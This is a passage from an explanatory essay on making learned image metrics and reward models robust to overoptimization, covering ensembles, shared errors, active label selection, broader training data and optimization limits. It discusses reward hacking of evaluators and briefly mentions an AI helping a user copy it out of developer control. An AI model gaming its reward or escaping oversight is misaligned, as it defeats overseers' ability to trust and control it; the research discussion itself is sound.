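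*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three such rules for reward models: the average score, the worst case (the lowest score), and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. A large "gold" reward model stood in for people and labelled the training data, and the researchers reversed 25% of the labels in some experiments to imitate human disagreement. They used ensembles of five smaller reward models to pick the best of up to 12,500 responses. With the noisy labels, selecting by the average eventually lowered the gold score, while the other two rules showed no such decline.

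Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion with human labels. The average usually matched or nearly matched the best of the other rules, and the minimum did worse overall. Variety among the members mattered more than the choice of rule. When the reward models selected summaries, a larger reward model rated the selected summary above an ordinary one 85.3% of the time with a single model, 87.3% with five that shared their pretraining, and 90% with five pretrained separately. One possible reason the studies differ is that the gold model was itself a language model, so its standard may have been easier for other language models to learn than people's.

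### Errors that every member shares

No way of combining the scores helps if all five metrics put a ruined restoration at distance 1. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse this problem for models that score the quality of answers. In the simplest case, each model's error is $c+u_j$, where $c$ is the same for all models and $u_j$ is independent for each. With $J$ models,

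$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average error}) = \mathrm{Var}(c)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u),$$

where disagreement is the variance of the scores around their average. Averaging reduces only the independent part of the error, and disagreement measures only that part.

If the shared and individual errors each have a variance of 0.5 and there are four models, the average error has a variance of 0.625 and the expected disagreement is 0.375. Without any shared error, the variance would be 0.125, but the expected disagreement would still be 0.375. We can't tell these cases apart from the scores alone. For example, if five metrics all give a restoration a distance of 1, the intended distance may be 1, or it may be 6 and all five metrics may be too low by 5, since the scores would be the same in both cases.

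Selection makes the shared error matter more. If someone picks the answer with the highest average score among $K$ candidates, that score overstates the answer's quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\ln K}$ in expectation, where $v$ is the variance of the average error. In the example with 32 candidates, the limit is about 2.6 for one model and 2.1 for four, and adding more models never brings it below 1.9. This limit grows much more slowly with $K$ than the earlier factor of $n$ for the best of $n$ candidates, but only because Afrin and Shihab assume that large errors are at least as rare as under a normal distribution. A metric that occasionally puts a ruined image at distance zero may violate that assumption.

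They also tested five scoring models on school mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem. On the 120 test problems, the answer with the highest average score was correct 10% of the time. The five other rules for combining the scores, including the minimum, were correct between 7.5% and 10.8% of the time, and none was clearly better than the average. Using all five models beat using one by about 3 percentage points. Most problems had no correct answer among the 32, so the test had little power to separate the rules.

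Detecting an error that all the metrics share requires evidence from outside the ensemble, such as human judgments of pairs on which the metrics agree. These judgments help only if people can recognize the error. Developers who send people only disputed pairs will miss shared errors. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier findings that ensembles underestimate their uncertainty on inputs far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

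### Labelling pairs on which the candidates disagree

Disputed pairs are still a natural choice for new labels, because any clear answer rules out some of the remaining metrics. Suppose that after the blur-only checks, $\sqrt{c}$, the distance for a colour shift of 1, could be anywhere from 0 to 10. Asking whether a colour shift of 1 is closer to the original than a blur of 5 halves that range, and seven well-chosen questions narrow it to less than 0.1 if every answer is correct. The most informative questions are the hardest to answer, because the last few compare changes that people find almost equally large.

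Choosing many questions at once can waste most of them. If developers pick 200 questions before seeing any answers, all 200 may be comparisons with a blur of about 5, which together reveal little more than one. *Batch Decorrelation for Active Metric Learning* (Kumari, Goru and colleagues, 2020) reports this effect for judgments of which foods taste alike. Three methods of choosing informative triplets beat random choice when the researchers added one triplet at a time, but did no better or did worse in batches of 200. To avoid this, the researchers collect a larger set of informative triplets and keep those that differ most from one another.

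Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, found that choosing the human comparisons on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed most was not significantly better than choosing at random. This was true both on summaries similar to the training data and on summaries of news articles, which the training data did not include. They tested several methods, using each to choose 4,096 comparisons of summaries from about 93,000. Each step drew 16 comparisons at random and kept the one the method scored as most informative.

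To find out why, Gleave and Irving replaced the people with a reward model trained on all the labels, so they knew the right answers exactly. The ensemble's disagreement correlated only weakly with its error, with a rank correlation of at most 0.36 even with 42 members. They suspect the members were too similar because they all started from one pretrained language model. They also note that the experiment covered a single task, and that specially constructed pairs might have been more informative than those in the collection.

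Later work on language models has not reversed this result. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reports little or no benefit from active selection with models of up to 7 billion parameters, though it tested only one selection method. Afrin and Shihab compared training on disputed prompts with training on random ones, but their three pairs of training runs were too few to show whether using disputed prompts helped.

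The same problem could easily affect distances. If five versions of LPIPS share a feature map and differ only in their channel weights, whatever that feature map discards can't make their distances differ. But the evidence is more favourable for distances than for reward models. *Active Perceptual Similarity Modeling with Auxiliary Information* (Heim, Berger and colleagues, 2015) reports learning a similarity model with far fewer questions than earlier selection methods needed to do equally well. *Active metric learning and classification using similarity queries* (2022) also reports an improvement over recent methods of choosing triplets. However, both papers compare selection methods with each other, so they don't by themselves show how much these methods improve on random choice.

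Disagreement between models of different designs may be more useful than disagreement between random seeds. In *Active Fine-Tuning from gMAD Examples Improves Blind Image Quality Assessment*, Wang and Ma (2020) used the group maximum differentiation method described earlier to find image pairs on which a learned model disagreed with nine other metrics. The learned model judges an image without its original, while the nine metrics use the original. They asked people to rate the images and retrained the learned model on the ratings. After several rounds, it outperformed the nine metrics in the same kind of comparison and kept its accuracy on older databases. That comparison favours the retrained model, but the search did find errors that training could correct.

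All these methods need people who can answer the selected questions, and disputed pairs may be stranger than random ones. *Active Metric Learning from Relative Comparisons* (2014) therefore allows for cases where a person can't answer. If developers force an answer anyway, they may eliminate the intended metric because of a guess.

### Broadening the training set

Developers can also add labels without waiting for the metrics to disagree. The essay *Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes widening the range of training examples until it covers the situations an AI system will face in use. It illustrates gaps in the training data with a network that learns to recognize forks.

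- If the network has seen forks with three and five tines, a four-tined fork is in a lake, surrounded by training data but missing from it.
- A fork with two or six tines is in a bay, since it resembles the training data in every respect except the number of tines.
- A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below against the light, is far out at sea.

The essay recommends adding examples that fill the lakes and bays in the training data, and varying details that should not matter, such as lighting. For an AI system, this would mean training on both everyday requests and high-stakes decisions, such as whether to help a user copy the system out of its developer's control. For an image metric, developers could add night scenes, scans of torn prints and the output of restorers. In the blur-only example, one exact measurement of a pair that differs only in colour would determine $c$.

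The author is unsure how much broader training would help and says it would not solve alignment on its own. It might also appear to work and then fail when it matters most. Training a system to hold beliefs about its goals that conflict with the rest of its training could backfire if the system later reasons its way to a different conclusion. This last concern does not apply to a metric because a metric doesn't reason about goals.

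The doubt about edge cases does apply. People may wonder whether an object with two tines is really a fork, and the author says developers have to think carefully about how they want the system to classify it. Likewise, before adding portraits with missing scars, developers have to decide how much a lost scar should count. Broadening therefore assumes that developers can list the kinds of pair that will come up in use, and that people can judge those pairs or at least agree on a convention.

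Optimized inputs are harder to cover because they depend on the metric. If developers label a restorer's failures and retrain the metric, a restorer trained on the new metric may produce different kinds of failures. Developers can repeat the process, but each round needs new judgments, and the failures may become harder for people to notice as the restorer improves.

### Limiting how hard a program optimizes

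Developers can also use a metric that may be wrong but limit how much a program optimizes for it. They can choose among fewer candidate outputs, stop a search early, or keep the result close to an output that people already trust.

Suppose people have placed a trusted restoration at distance 3 from the original, and a program may change its pixels by a total length of at most 0.5. If the intended metric obeys the Lipschitz bound described earlier with $K=1$, the changed restoration lies between 2.5 and 3.5 from the original, even if the learned metric is badly wrong. But the same limit prevents the program from improving the restoration by more than 0.5, and the guarantee fails if the intended metric breaks the bound.

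For language models, developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the model's original behaviour. Coste and colleagues found that cautious ensembles reduced the decline in the gold score during training, but eliminated it only when combined with such a penalty. A small penalty weight of 0.01 was enough. With a single reward model and noisy labels, preventing the decline required a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final score. Better scoring and weaker optimization can therefore complement each other. Eisenstein and colleagues found that separately pretrained ensembles achieved higher rewards for the same amount of change, but they point out that a penalty doesn't correct the reward model's errors. It also discourages real improvements.

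Developers need human judgments to choose the limit, because the learned metric's score usually keeps improving after the results start to get worse. They can run the restorer at several strengths, show people samples from each, and stop before the quality falls. People then judge only images fairly close to ones they already know, which is easier than judging arbitrary images. But if the damage is too subtle for people to notice, developers will set the limit too high.
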